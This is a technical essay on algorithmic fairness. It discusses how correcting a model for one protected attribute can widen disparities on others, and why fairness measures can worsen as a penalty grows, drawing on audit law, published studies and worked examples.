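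Developers have a practical reason to correct only the one or two attributes that somebody checks. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or choose whom to promote unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in its FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the audit must at least compare selection or scoring rates across sexes, across racial and ethnic groups, and across combinations of the two, so an audit can omit age.

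The categories seem to be based on data that employers already have. DCWP's *Statement of Basis and Purpose of Proposed Rule* tied the audit to the race, ethnicity and sex categories that employers report to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Auditors are also not allowed to infer missing demographic details.

Employers must publish a summary of the audit results, but the law does not require them to act on it. A vendor who wants good published numbers has a reason to correct for sex and ethnicity. The required audit would not reveal whether that correction had widened a gap by age. Auditors may test more than the law requires, and employers must still obey other discrimination laws.

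Enforcement began in July 2023. In August 2026, DCWP's official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed the law and its rule and invited complaints. WilmerHale, which published *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), told clients in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

### Eleven methods on five datasets

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023), Chen, Sarro and colleagues corrected models for one attribute at a time and measured fairness on another. They used five datasets with two protected attributes each. The attributes are sex and race in Adult, COMPAS and two healthcare datasets (Mep15 and Mep16), and sex and age in Default, which records whether customers failed to repay debts.

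The experiment covered 11 correction methods, four kinds of model and three fairness measures. One measure was the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions, which corresponds to demographic parity. The other two compared error rates between groups. With ten attributes to correct, four models and three measures, each method had 120 scenarios. Chen and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times with different random splits of the data.

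Fairness on the ignored attribute got worse in 57.5% of scenarios on average, but a method with no effect on that attribute would appear to make it worse about half the time by chance. The share of scenarios with a "significantly large" worsening is more informative, and it averaged 29.1%. Chen and colleagues defined "large" using Cliff's delta, which measures how little the corrected and uncorrected runs overlap, so a small change in a gap can count as large if it is consistent.

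| Method | How it works | Ignored attribute got worse | Significantly large worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic training examples to balance groups | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject Option Classification | Changes uncertain decisions to favour the disadvantaged group | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta Fair Classifier | Optimises for fairness during training | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Prejudice Remover | Adds a fairness penalty | 70.8% | 45.0% |
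| Adversarial Debiasing | Trains the model to hide the attribute from an adversary | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| Disparate Impact Remover | Adjusts the inputs | 54.2% | 1.7% |
| FairMask | Replaces the attribute with a prediction of it | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Reweighting | Gives training examples different weights | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Calibrated Equalized Odds | Changes some predictions after training | 37.5% | 4.2% |
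| MAAT | Combines an accurate model with a fair one | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Equalized Odds Processing | Changes some predictions after training | 22.5% | 3.3% |

The average combines methods with very different effects on fairness for the ignored attribute. Reweighting's results were almost exactly what a method with no effect would produce. Equalized Odds Processing usually improved fairness for that attribute. Fair-SMOTE nearly always worsened it, probably because balancing the data on one attribute can unbalance the data on another.

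Correcting for one attribute can widen the gap on another even when the two are not strongly associated. Reject Option Classification, for example, gives favourable outcomes to people near the decision boundary who belong to the disadvantaged group, and unfavourable outcomes to the others near it. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the people near the boundary are white women and non-white men, since both have one advantage and one disadvantage. If so, using the method to correct for sex helps the white women at the expense of the non-white men, which widens the racial gap.

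Some of the worst results may reflect poor methods. When Chen and colleagues gave the methods both attributes, they measured the largest gap between any two subgroups, such as white men and non-white women. Reject Option Classification reduced this gap in only 6.7% of scenarios and Meta Fair Classifier in 28.3%. These methods do badly even when they take both attributes into account, so ignoring one can't be their main problem.

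Prejudice Remover is the closest of the 11 methods to the approach of Lee and colleagues, and the second attribute does seem to matter for it. Penalising one attribute usually made fairness worse for the other, but penalising both reduced the largest subgroup gap in 75.0% of scenarios. However, the F1 score fell by 10.4% with both attributes, compared with 3.4% with one. Accuracy, which is less sensitive to poor performance on the rarer outcome, fell by only 1.6% and 0.4% respectively.

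### Does the association between attributes predict the harm?

Chen and colleagues also examined why correcting for one attribute can worsen fairness for another. They coded the advantaged group as 1 and the disadvantaged group as 0 for each attribute, and reasoned that if the same people are advantaged on both, correcting for one should help with the other, as in the benefit case of the linear analysis. They found a rank correlation of −0.640 (p < 0.05) between the attributes' correlation and the share of scenarios in which fairness for the ignored attribute worsened. Fairness therefore tended to worsen less often when the attributes were more positively correlated.

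| Dataset | Correlation between attributes | Worse after correcting for sex | Worse after correcting for race or age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.101 | 44.7% (race) | 56.8% (sex) |
| COMPAS | 0.068 | 40.9% (race) | 33.3% (sex) |
| Mep15 | −0.015 | 74.2% (race) | 64.4% (sex) |
| Mep16 | −0.016 | 48.5% (race) | 51.5% (sex) |
| Default | −0.069 | 84.1% (age) | 76.5% (sex) |

*The attribute in brackets is the one that the correction ignored.*

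The direction is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than the p-value implies. The calculation treats the table as ten independent observations, although there are only five datasets and each correlation appears twice. A better test keeps the two results from each dataset together and reassigns the five correlations in every possible order. In 32 of the 120 orders, the rank correlation is at least as strong as −0.640 in either direction, which gives a p-value of 0.27. The result also depends heavily on the Default dataset, without which the rank correlation weakens to −0.29.

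The associations are also very weak. If both attributes are inputs to a linear model and the groups are about equal in size, a correlation of 0.1 means that closing a 20-percentage-point gap on one attribute changes the gap on the other by about 2 points. Mep15 and Mep16 have nearly the same correlation and the same number of features, but the average share of harmful scenarios is 69% in one and 50% in the other, so something besides the association must account for the difference.

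These data therefore don't show what happens when attributes are strongly associated. The COMPAS rows concern race and sex, so they aren't evidence about ethnicity and age either. There is some other evidence for the link, however. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) cites a comparison of healthcare classifiers by Dang and colleagues, who found that unintended harm depended on the correction method and, above all, on correlations between attributes.

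### Quotas and the most disadvantaged subgroup

In *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups*, Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020) studied a simpler correction, a quota that reserves places for each group in proportion to its size and fills them with that group's highest scorers. They asked how the quota affects people who differ on an attribute it isn't based on.

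In their model, everyone has a true quality $q$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, regardless of group. Each person is green or orange, and either a star or a circle. The quota applies to colour and ignores shape. Half the people are green and half are stars, but the attributes overlap: a fraction $f<\tfrac12$ of greens are circles, and the same fraction of oranges are stars. The selectors see only a biased score,

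$$\hat q=q-d_{\text{colour}}\,\mathbf 1[\text{green}]-d_{\text{shape}}\,\mathbf 1[\text{star}].$$

Their main example has $f=0.2$, a bonus of 0.5 for greens ($d_{\text{colour}}=-0.5$) and a penalty of 1.5 for stars. Greens score higher than oranges of the same shape, but 80% of greens are stars, so greens average −0.7 and oranges average −0.3. Someone who looks only at colour will conclude that greens are the disadvantaged group. The table gives each subgroup's chance of selection, calculated from the model, when the top 20% get places.

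| Subgroup | Share of population | Bias in score | Selected without quota | Selected with colour quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green circles | 10% | +0.5 | 49.6% | 59.1% |
| Orange circles | 40% | 0 | 30.5% | 24.6% |
| Green stars | 40% | −1.0 | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| Orange stars | 10% | −1.5 | 2.2% | 1.4% |

The quota equalises the two colours, but it also helps the most favoured subgroup and takes more than a third of their places from orange stars, who were already the worst off. In general, greens average $-(1-f)d_{\text{shape}}-d_{\text{colour}}$ and oranges average $-f d_{\text{shape}}$. Oranges are ahead, and the quota therefore hurts orange stars, when

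$$d_{\text{shape}}>\frac{-d_{\text{colour}}}{1-2f}.$$

The threshold is 0.83 in this example. It comes from comparing averages, so it is only approximate when selecting from the top of the distribution. As the association between colour and shape disappears, $f$ approaches one half and the threshold grows without limit.

This condition concerns the worst-off subgroup, here orange stars. The overall gap on the ignored attribute can narrow when that subgroup does worse and widen when it does better. In the example, the quota on colour hurts orange stars but narrows the gap by shape, because the selection rate of stars rises from 5.7% to 8.5% and that of circles falls from 34.3% to 31.5%. If the penalty for stars is only 0.5, which is below the threshold, greens appear advantaged and the quota moves places to oranges, who are mostly circles. Orange stars gain, but the gap between circles and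 stars widens from 5.4 to 8.8 percentage points. An audit of shape alone would therefore be misleading about the quota's effect on the worst-off subgroup in both cases.

A quota can also lower the average true quality of the people selected. In the simulations, a colour quota raised quality when the attributes were uncorrelated, but with $f=0.2$ it sometimes lowered quality, for instance when the selectors had a strong bias about shape but none about colour. Smirnov and colleagues compare this case to employers who penalise gendered behaviour rather than gender itself.

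They also applied the idea to four real datasets, with mixed success. Among 5,779 employees of the City of Chicago, a quota for women in the best-paid positions would further reduce the already small share held by men who work part-time. In a database of 80,210 scientists, a quota for women among the most cited would further reduce the share of men outside the United States. Both results make sense, but neither requires an association between the attributes, because a quota for women raises the threshold for every man, including men who are disadvantaged in some other way.

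The remaining results are harder to interpret. In Russian school data, Smirnov and colleagues consider a quota for students from smaller cities and conclude that poorer students from smaller cities would lose places. That can't follow from the quota as described: if students from smaller cities get more places, their cutoff falls, and no subgroup among them can lose. In the COMPAS data, the description names ethnicity as the attribute to correct but then discusses an adjustment for gender. The finding that non-African-American men would become rarer among the highest risk scores makes sense only for the gender adjustment. (Being rare there is good for defendants, since a high score makes release less likely.)

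The main text of the journal version, *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of the most under-represented groups* (2021), leaves out the four datasets. The theoretical example is sound and shows that quotas can harm the worst-off subgroup, but it is still unclear how often this happens in real selections.

### Penalising a coarse version of ethnicity

Even a correction for the right attribute can leave disparities if its categories are too broad. Before their main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a COMPAS model with a penalty that distinguished only Caucasian from non-Caucasian defendants, as some earlier work had done. The penalty reduced the difference in average predicted reoffending between those two groups, but gaps remained between men and women, among the finer ethnic groups, and among combinations of sex and ethnicity. When Lee and colleagues penalised the full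 set of protected attributes, the averages became similar across all these groups.

The gaps among finer ethnic groups survived because the correction used only two categories, Caucasian and non-Caucasian. Suppose three-quarters of non-Caucasian defendants belong to groups with an average prediction of 0.50, and the rest belong to groups with an average of 0.30. Together they average 0.45. If Caucasian defendants also average 0.45, there is no difference in means between the two categories. A distance covariance penalty on the same two categories also pools the non-Caucasian groups, so it doesn't measure the differences among them.

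This comparison is good evidence that protection on one attribute doesn't always extend to others, but not that the penalty made those other disparities worse. It also doesn't cover age.

### Language models

Li and colleagues reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that training an image classifier not to rely on one misleading cue, such as the background of a photograph, could make it rely more on another. Recent studies have looked for the same effect with social biases in language models.

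Paraschou and colleagues trained three language models to be fairer about gender and tested them on nine attributes. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards. The training and test questions came from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark about stereotypes. Half of its questions are ambiguous. For example, one describes parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher and asks who is good at the job, without any information about either, so the correct answer is that one can't tell. The other half contain enough information to tell which person is the answer. Paraschou and colleagues trained the models on 3,847 gender questions, using a method that teaches a model to prefer the correct answer over a wrong one.

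Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. Accuracy on ambiguous questions also rose for most attributes, with physical appearance the main exception. On ambiguous race questions, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 11.6 percentage points.

| Change in accuracy on physical appearance, in percentage points | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |
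| Questions with enough information | +25.1 | +20.3 | +8.8 |

Llama also got worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) and disability (by 4.0 points). The appendix contains misprints, including a p-value above 1, but the physical appearance figures are consistent with the overall totals.

Paraschou and colleagues interpret the declines as bias spilling over from gender to other attributes. Another plausible explanation is that the models became too willing to name a person when they didn't have enough information. Half of the training questions rewarded them for naming a person, and they became much better at doing so when they had enough information. Accuracy doesn't distinguish a stereotyped guess from one that goes against the stereotype, so a fall in accuracy is not necessarily a rise in bias. Training the same models on similar questions unrelated to social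 groups would be a useful control.

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) report more widespread harm. They applied four techniques to ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, race, religion and profession in turn. The techniques included editing a model's weights, removing a "bias direction" from its internal activations and instructing it to avoid stereotypes. In 31.5% of the tests on untargeted categories, the model's score got significantly worse.

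This score measures both whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to anti-stereotyped ones and whether it prefers sensible sentences to irrelevant ones. A model can therefore lose points by becoming less coherent, even if it hasn't become more biased. That seems to have happened often, since seven of the ten models became less coherent on average. The interventions significantly improved the score on their own target in only 20.6% of experiments, and those aimed at profession lowered the profession score by 3.2 points on average. The religion results are also noisy because they come from only 78 examples. Chand and colleagues show that these techniques are unreliable, but much of the harm may be general damage to the models rather than a trade of one bias for another.

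### Image models

Image generators provide a more direct test, because one can count who appears in the pictures. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of people in 26 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used an existing tool to balance the pictures on one of eight characteristics at a time, and measured the other seven. The characteristics included gender, age and ethnicity, as well as clothing and whether the person was indoors. In 29.4% of cases, the correction moved another characteristic further from an even split.

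They also developed a way to predict these effects before making the correction. Suppose a model draws South Asian athletes almost entirely as men. Asking it for equal numbers of athletes from each ethnic group will add many men, and the gender balance may get worse. The method generates pictures for each ethnic group separately, combines them in equal numbers and measures the resulting gender balance. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the results of the actual correction.

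This supports the role of association better than the correlations in the study by Chen and colleagues do. The relevant association is between the attributes in the model's own output, which can differ from the association in the population. The measurements still have problems. Another AI model labelled the pictures, and Shukla and colleagues found that deliberately changing 5% of its answers altered the predicted effects by 10%. The results also depend on the choice of an even split as the target. When the researchers instead used real photographs of programmers as the target, making clothing more varied counted as a harm, because most of the programmers in the photographs dressed informally.

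Correcting one attribute can also increase diversity in others. For *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), two people labelled 600 images from an original model and 600 from a corrected one. Correcting pictures of chief executives for age also made them more ethnically diverse. The number of Black executives rose from 0 to 70, and Asian executives from 20 to 79. Correcting pictures of nurses for gender made them more diverse in both age and ethnicity.

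The paper also counts the firefighter result as a success. After a correction for ethnicity, the share of young firefighters fell from 68.5% to 26.5%. If the goal is for half of them to be young, the correction overshot, taking the share from 18.5 points too high to 23.5 points too low.

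## Why a fairness measure can worsen as the penalty grows

In the overshoot and harm cases, the age disparity grew because the penalty left age out. But Lee and colleagues penalised dependence on sex, ethnicity and age together in their main COMPAS experiment, and a fairness measure still stopped improving, which spillover onto an ignored attribute can't explain.

### What has to improve

The earlier proof that a penalty never rises with λ assumed that training finds the best model. Real training only gets close. Suppose that the model trained at penalty strength $a$ ends with an objective $\varepsilon_a$ above the lowest possible value, and that the model trained at a larger strength $b$ ends $\varepsilon_b$ above it. The two optimality inequalities become

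$$L_a+a\psi_a\le L_b+a\psi_b+\varepsilon_a,\qquad L_b+b\psi_b\le L_a+b\psi_a+\varepsilon_b.$$

Adding them and cancelling the losses gives

$$\psi_b-\psi_a\le\frac{\varepsilon_a+\varepsilon_b}{b-a}.$$

If training is exact, the right-hand side is zero and the penalty on the training data never rises. The first inequality then gives $L_a\le L_b$, so the training loss never falls. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) describes a trade-off "rather than monotone improvement in all metrics"; that trade-off is this loss of accuracy, which is normal.

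If training is inexact, the penalty can rise as λ grows, but only by a limited amount. Suppose each run ends 0.002 above its minimum and λ increases from 40 to 60. The penalty can then rise by at most 0.0002. This is negligible if the penalty was 0.01, but it is half of a penalty that has already fallen to 0.0004.

In published sweeps over λ, disparities mostly shrink as λ grows, as expected. *Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) tried 12 weights on a disparity term, with 100 fits at each, and found little disparity when the weight was large. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) benchmarked methods that correct for unfairness during training, one yes-or-no protected attribute at a time. Across 13,110 runs, stronger settings usually produced smaller gaps between groups, except with adversarial debiasing, where the results were scattered.

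A curve that rises anyway must have a cause outside the theorem. There are five main candidates:

1. The measure covers only part of what the penalty covers.
2. The measure and the penalty respond to different features of the predictions.
3. The developer computes the measure on people who were not in the training data.
4. Training stops short of the best model.
5. The rise is random variation between runs.

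Of these five causes, only the first depends on an association between protected attributes. The spillover from a penalty that leaves out an attribute also depends on such an association. The other four causes can make a fairness measure worsen as the penalty grows even when there is only one protected attribute.

### One disparity can grow while the total shrinks

Take the linear model again, but penalise both attributes, so that training minimises squared error plus $\lambda(c_1^2+c_2^2)$. The corrected prediction is now the original prediction minus a multiple of each guess:

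$$\hat y=\hat y_0-\lambda c_1\hat s_1-\lambda c_2\hat s_2.$$

Taking the covariance with each attribute gives $c=d-\lambda Kc$, and therefore

$$c=(I+\lambda K)^{-1}d,$$

where $K$ is the covariance matrix of the two guesses, as before. The table uses $k_{11}=k_{22}=1$, $k_{12}=-0.5$ and $d=(0.4,\,0.05)$. These are the numbers of the earlier harm case, in which inputs that suggest minority membership also suggest older age.

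| λ | $c_1$ (ethnicity) | $c_2$ (age) | Total penalised, $c_1^2+c_2^2$ | $c_2$ if $k_{12}=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.1625 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.080 | 0.0848 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.080 | 0.0548 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.069 | 0.0291 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.044 | 0.0091 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.027 | 0.0031 | 0.005 |

The total falls at every step, as it must by the theorem. The age disparity rises by more than half before falling, and doesn't return to its original size until λ = 4. If the two guesses are uncorrelated, the age disparity falls from the start.

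The age disparity rises because the ethnic disparity is initially eight times as large. With a squared penalty, a small reduction in the ethnic disparity then lowers the penalty eight times as much as an equal reduction in the age disparity, so training reduces the ethnic disparity even when this slightly increases the age disparity. As the ethnic disparity shrinks, this trade lowers the penalty by less and eventually reverses.

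With both disparities positive, $c_2$ rises at the start exactly when

$$-k_{12}d_1>k_{22}d_2.$$

A fairness measure can therefore worsen only if the guesses are correlated and the two disparities differ in size. If both disparities started at 0.4, both would fall steadily as the penalty grew, even with $k_{12}=-0.5$.

A disparity can also grow as the penalty increases when $k_{12}$ is positive. With $k_{12}=0.5$ and everything else unchanged, the age disparity shrinks to zero at λ = 1/3, changes sign, grows to about 0.031 in absolute value near λ = 2, and then shrinks again.

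This is the most direct way for associated attributes to produce a non-monotone fairness curve, but the possible shapes are limited. No matter how the guesses are correlated, both covariances go to zero as λ grows, and with two attributes, the size of either one can rise over only one interval of λ. The linear model can therefore explain a temporary rise in a disparity covered by the penalty, but not one that continues at very large λ.

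This can also happen within a single attribute that has several categories. Membership of one ethnic group rules out membership of the others, so the indicators for the groups are negatively correlated. The disparity for a small group can grow for a while even as the total penalty falls.

A measure that covers all the attributes is less exposed to this problem, but it may weight them differently from the penalty. In the example, a measure of the form $c_1^2+wc_2^2$ rises at first if $w$ is above 20. That is a large difference in weights, but the choice of units alone can create large differences. *Distance Metrics for Measuring Joint Dependence with Application to Causal Inference* (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2018) proves that multiplying a variable by a constant multiplies its squared distance covariance by the constant's absolute value. Recording age in months instead of years therefore makes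 the age term 12 times as large.

Developers can also set the weights deliberately. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) gives each group its own penalty weight, tries many random sets of weights, and keeps the set with the best combined score for accuracy and fairness in cross-validation. This method doesn't assume that a fairness measure improves steadily as a penalty weight grows.

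### The measure and the penalty can respond to different things

An easy way to lower many penalties is to compress the predictions, moving each one towards the average by the same proportion. By Chakraborty and Zhang's scaling rule, compressing predictions by half halves the squared distance covariance. But compression leaves UF and the JSD unchanged, as in the earlier insurance example.

In the counted example with age as the only input, the model can close the ethnic gap only by bringing its two scores, 0.6 and 0.3, closer together. Let $t$ be the share of the original difference that remains. Compression adds $0.0225(1-t)^2$ to the squared error, and the squared distance covariance with ethnicity is $0.003t$. Minimising

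$$0.0225(1-t)^2+\lambda\cdot0.003\,t$$

gives $t=1-\lambda/15$. The penalty falls in a straight line and reaches zero at λ = 15, where everyone gets 0.45. Until then, the two scores remain distinct and each ethnic group gets them in the same proportions as before. The JSD by ethnicity therefore stays at 0.020 and UF stays at 0.04, and both drop to zero only when the model has become useless.

In practice, the measured JSD often falls when the scores are compressed, because developers group predictions into bins to compute it. With bins 0.1 wide, both scores land in the same bin once λ passes 10, so the measured JSD is zero. The model still gives young and old defendants different scores, and a court could rank them by those scores.

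Models with more inputs can do better than pure compression, so their curves are less extreme. A developer can also choose a penalty that compression doesn't change. Zhong and Tandon (2023), in *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization*, penalise F-divergences, which compare distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. Rescaling the predictions doesn't change that ratio. The JSD is a weighted average of one F-divergence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a developer penalised the JSD, the theorem would apply directly to the JSD on the training data.

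UF is a ratio, so it can rise when its denominator falls. Suppose groups A and B are the same size. Half of group A get a prediction of 0.2 and half get 0.8, while half of group B get 0.5 and half get 0.6. A penalty on distance covariance favors making the two distributions more alike, for example by changing group A's predictions to 0.4 and 0.6.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in group means | 0.05 | 0.05 |
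| dCov² | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| JSD | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| UF | 0.013 | 0.091 |

The distributions are much closer after the change, and the averages are unchanged. But UF is about seven times as large, because the total variance of the predictions has fallen sharply. A rise in UF therefore doesn't always mean a loss of fairness, and a developer who sees one should check the numerator and denominator separately.

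In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) penalise the variance of the group averages, which is the numerator of UF. They point out that common dependence penalties can reduce accuracy even when the group averages are equal. Their penalty brings the theorem's guarantee closer to UF, but only for the numerator.

A penalty on averages can make a measure of whole distributions much worse. In the counted example with age and ethnicity as inputs, the JSD by ethnicity again starts at 0.020. Even at a tiny λ, a penalty on the squared covariance with ethnicity leaves the two groups with no scores in common, as before. The JSD therefore jumps to 0.69, the maximum for two groups of equal size, while the gap in averages shrinks towards zero. The jump is so large because the model has only four possible scores. Wider bins may hide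 it, depending on where their edges fall.

Many penalties act on a model's raw scores, but the people affected care about its decisions. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) examines penalties and constraints that use the covariance between raw scores and group membership. Adding the same constant to every score leaves this covariance unchanged, but it moves people across the cutoff and can greatly change the gap in decisions between groups.

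They also trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset with increasingly strict limits on the covariance. For flexible classifiers, the limit did not affect the gap in decisions. It helped only when ordinary regularisation kept the classifier simple. Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the limit by greatly changing a few people's scores, which alters few decisions.

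The same paper contains an unusually clear example of a gap that shrinks and then grows. Its authors penalised an approximation of the *signed* gap in decisions, which is positive when one group is ahead and negative when the other is. As λ increased on the Adult data, the gap moved smoothly from favouring one group, through zero, to favouring the other. The theorem still holds, because a signed penalty can keep falling after it passes zero. But a plot of the size of the gap would go down and then up, and this happened with one yes-or-no protected attribute. Under fairly mild conditions, the gap changes continuously with λ, so *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* recommends a binary search for the λ at which it is zero. (Penalties such as distance covariance have their minimum at independence, so they don't reward a model for reversing the gap.)

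The link to fairness can be even weaker if the penalty doesn't involve the predictions. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model to predict which human-rights violations applicants allege before the European Court of Human Rights. Their penalty pushed the model's representations of opposite words related to warmth and competence, two dimensions along which people stereotype groups, further apart.

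They then compared documents that mention certain gender or ethnic terms with documents that don't. At four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.5, the average gap in predicted violations was never smaller than in the model without a penalty. Pairing the words at random gave much the same result. The theorem implies only that the penalised word representations should change as intended, and there was little reason to expect the gap in predictions to shrink as well.

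A similar mismatch arises when the penalty uses an estimate of group membership, as in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. The guarantee then applies to the model's dependence on that estimate, so fairness measured on the real groups can change differently as the penalty grows.

### New data

The theorem doesn't cover validation data. A flexible model can lower the training penalty partly by fitting chance features of the people in the training set, which doesn't help with new people. The validation curve can therefore level off while the training penalty keeps falling towards zero, and can rise if a larger λ makes the model fit those chance features more closely.

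Even for a perfectly fair model, some measures can't reach zero on a finite sample. Suppose predictions are independent of group membership, and a developer computes the JSD for $n$ people in $G$ groups, with predictions sorted into $B$ bins. Random differences between the groups then produce an average JSD of about

$$\frac{(G-1)(B-1)}{2n}.$$

With 10 groups, 10 bins and 1,000 people, the average is 0.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.006. The approximation requires reasonably full bins, so it is less accurate when some subgroups are very small. For UF, the corresponding average is $(G-1)/(n-1)$, or about 0.009. The unbiased estimate of squared distance covariance averages zero.

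A model with perfect parity and a penalty of about zero could therefore still have a JSD that stays near 0.04, so a flat curve near this floor doesn't mean that the correction has failed. The floor can also move with λ, because λ affects how many bins the predictions occupy. If the predictions spread from five bins to eight, the floor rises even if parity still holds.

More data lowers the floor, and so does using fewer groups or bins, although fewer groups can hide differences between subgroups.

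### Inexact training

**Step size.** Neural networks learn by taking many small steps that reduce the objective. A step size that works without a penalty can be too large with one, because the penalty makes the objective steeper. In the linear model with standardised, uncorrelated inputs and a penalty on one attribute, plain gradient descent converges only if the step size $\eta$ satisfies

$$\eta<\frac{1}{1+\lambda k_{11}}.$$

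With $k_{11}=1$, a step size of 0.05 works well at λ = 0. At λ = 15, the covariance with the protected attribute swings around its final value before settling. Above λ = 19, the swings grow and training fails. A developer might wrongly conclude that the data made strong fairness impossible. Optimisers that adapt their steps to the steepness of the objective reduce the problem, and Lee and colleagues use one of these, AdaHessian.

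Lee and colleagues chose the network's size, learning rate and other settings at λ = 0 and kept them fixed during the sweep. This isolates the effect of λ, but the settings may work poorly at large values of λ. If the developer chooses new settings at every λ, they can't tell whether λ or the settings changed the fairness measure, because the settings affect fairness too. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* finds accurate and fair models by changing only such settings, and reports that more strongly regularised models tend to be less biased.

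**Early stopping.** Developers often stop training when performance on validation data no longer improves. This prevents overfitting but can leave the objective well above its minimum, and the gap may vary with λ. For example, if the stopping rule uses only prediction error, a strong penalty may make that error rise early and end training before the model has converged. Lee and colleagues warn that the penalty can look small after early stopping while the subgroups' prediction distributions are still dispersed.

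Han and colleagues found that fairness measures varied more than accuracy during training on tabular and image data. Fairness was more stable when they let the learning rate decay to a very low value before stopping.

**Small batches.** Networks usually train on small batches of people, and a penalty computed on a batch can differ systematically from the penalty on the full data. Take the squared difference between two group averages. In a random batch with $n_1$ and $n_0$ people from the two groups, its expected value is

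$$(\text{true gap})^2+\frac{\sigma_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{n_0},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of predictions within the groups. With 32 people from each group and standard deviations of 0.2, the last two terms add up to 0.0025, which is as much as a true gap of 0.05 would contribute. Once the true gap is smaller than that, most of the penalty comes from sampling noise. The model can reduce this noise by compressing everyone's predictions, which lowers accuracy and does nothing for parity.

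An unbiased estimate of squared distance covariance avoids this problem, because its average over random batches equals the value for the whole population. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that training on small batches can be efficient for two kinds of unfairness penalty. One is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions. For two groups, squared distance covariance is proportional to a squared discrepancy of this kind.

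Fairness within every batch doesn't guarantee fairness overall either. Suppose one batch is 80% minority and everyone in it gets a score of 0.6, while another batch of the same size is 20% minority and everyone in it gets 0.3. Neither batch has a gap, but over both batches the minority averages 0.54 and the majority 0.36. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) derives an upper bound on the overall gap that grows with the differences in batch composition. Giving every batch the same mix of groups removes this problem.

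**Adversaries.** Some methods train a second network to estimate the penalty. In Zhong and Tandon's method, this network estimates the divergence between groups, and the two networks are trained in turn. The estimate is at best a lower bound on the true divergence. If the second network hasn't adapted to recent changes in the main network, training can lower the estimate without making the main network fairer, and a larger λ gives that reduction more weight in the loss. This may be part of why Han and colleagues found adversarial debiasing hard to control, although they didn't test this explanation.

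**Poor solutions.** Training can also settle on a solution much worse than the best one, as it did in the experiments with celebrity photographs. The shortfall $\varepsilon$ may then be too large for the theorem to constrain the curve much.

### Random variation between runs

Two networks trained at the same λ will differ if they start from different random weights or train on different random splits of the data. Han and colleagues measured this variation for models trained without a penalty, using ten trials per dataset.

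| Dataset | People | Gap by sex, in percentage points | Gap by race, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 12.2 ± 0.7 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 13.4 ± 2.5 | 16.8 ± 3.5 |

*Average difference in the rate of positive predictions, ± the standard deviation across trials.*

The variation on COMPAS is roughly four to five times as large as on Adult. With a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the difference between two averages of ten independent runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The race gap would have to differ by around 3 points between two values of λ for the difference to be convincing. Han and colleagues varied the data split as well as the starting weights, so a sweep on one fixed split should be less noisy, but it would not show how much the results depend on that split.

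El Kacemi and colleagues show how misleading a single run can be. In their first run, the penalty appeared to improve the F1 score by 0.014, but it lowered the score in each of the other four runs, and the average change was −0.014.

Their fairness sweep is just as easy to overinterpret. The gender gap averaged 0.149 without a penalty and between 0.152 and 0.159 with one, and the ethnicity gap was also slightly higher at all four penalty strengths. These eight increases are not eight independent pieces of evidence that the penalty did harm, because for each attribute, the same five runs without a penalty are the baseline for all four comparisons. If the gap in those runs was slightly low by chance, every penalty strength would look worse. The largest increase, 0.010, is about one standard deviation of the baseline runs.

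Noise matters most where the true curve is nearly flat. Suppose fairness has stopped changing and a developer measures it at six values of λ, with independent noise in each measurement. All 720 orderings of the six results are then equally likely, and only one is a steady decline, so the measure will almost certainly rise at least once.

Using the same random seeds at every λ lets the developer compare runs that started from the same weights. If the measure rises between two values of λ for nearly every seed, the rise is probably real for that data split, but any of the other four causes could still explain it.

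## The COMPAS experiment with ethnicity and age

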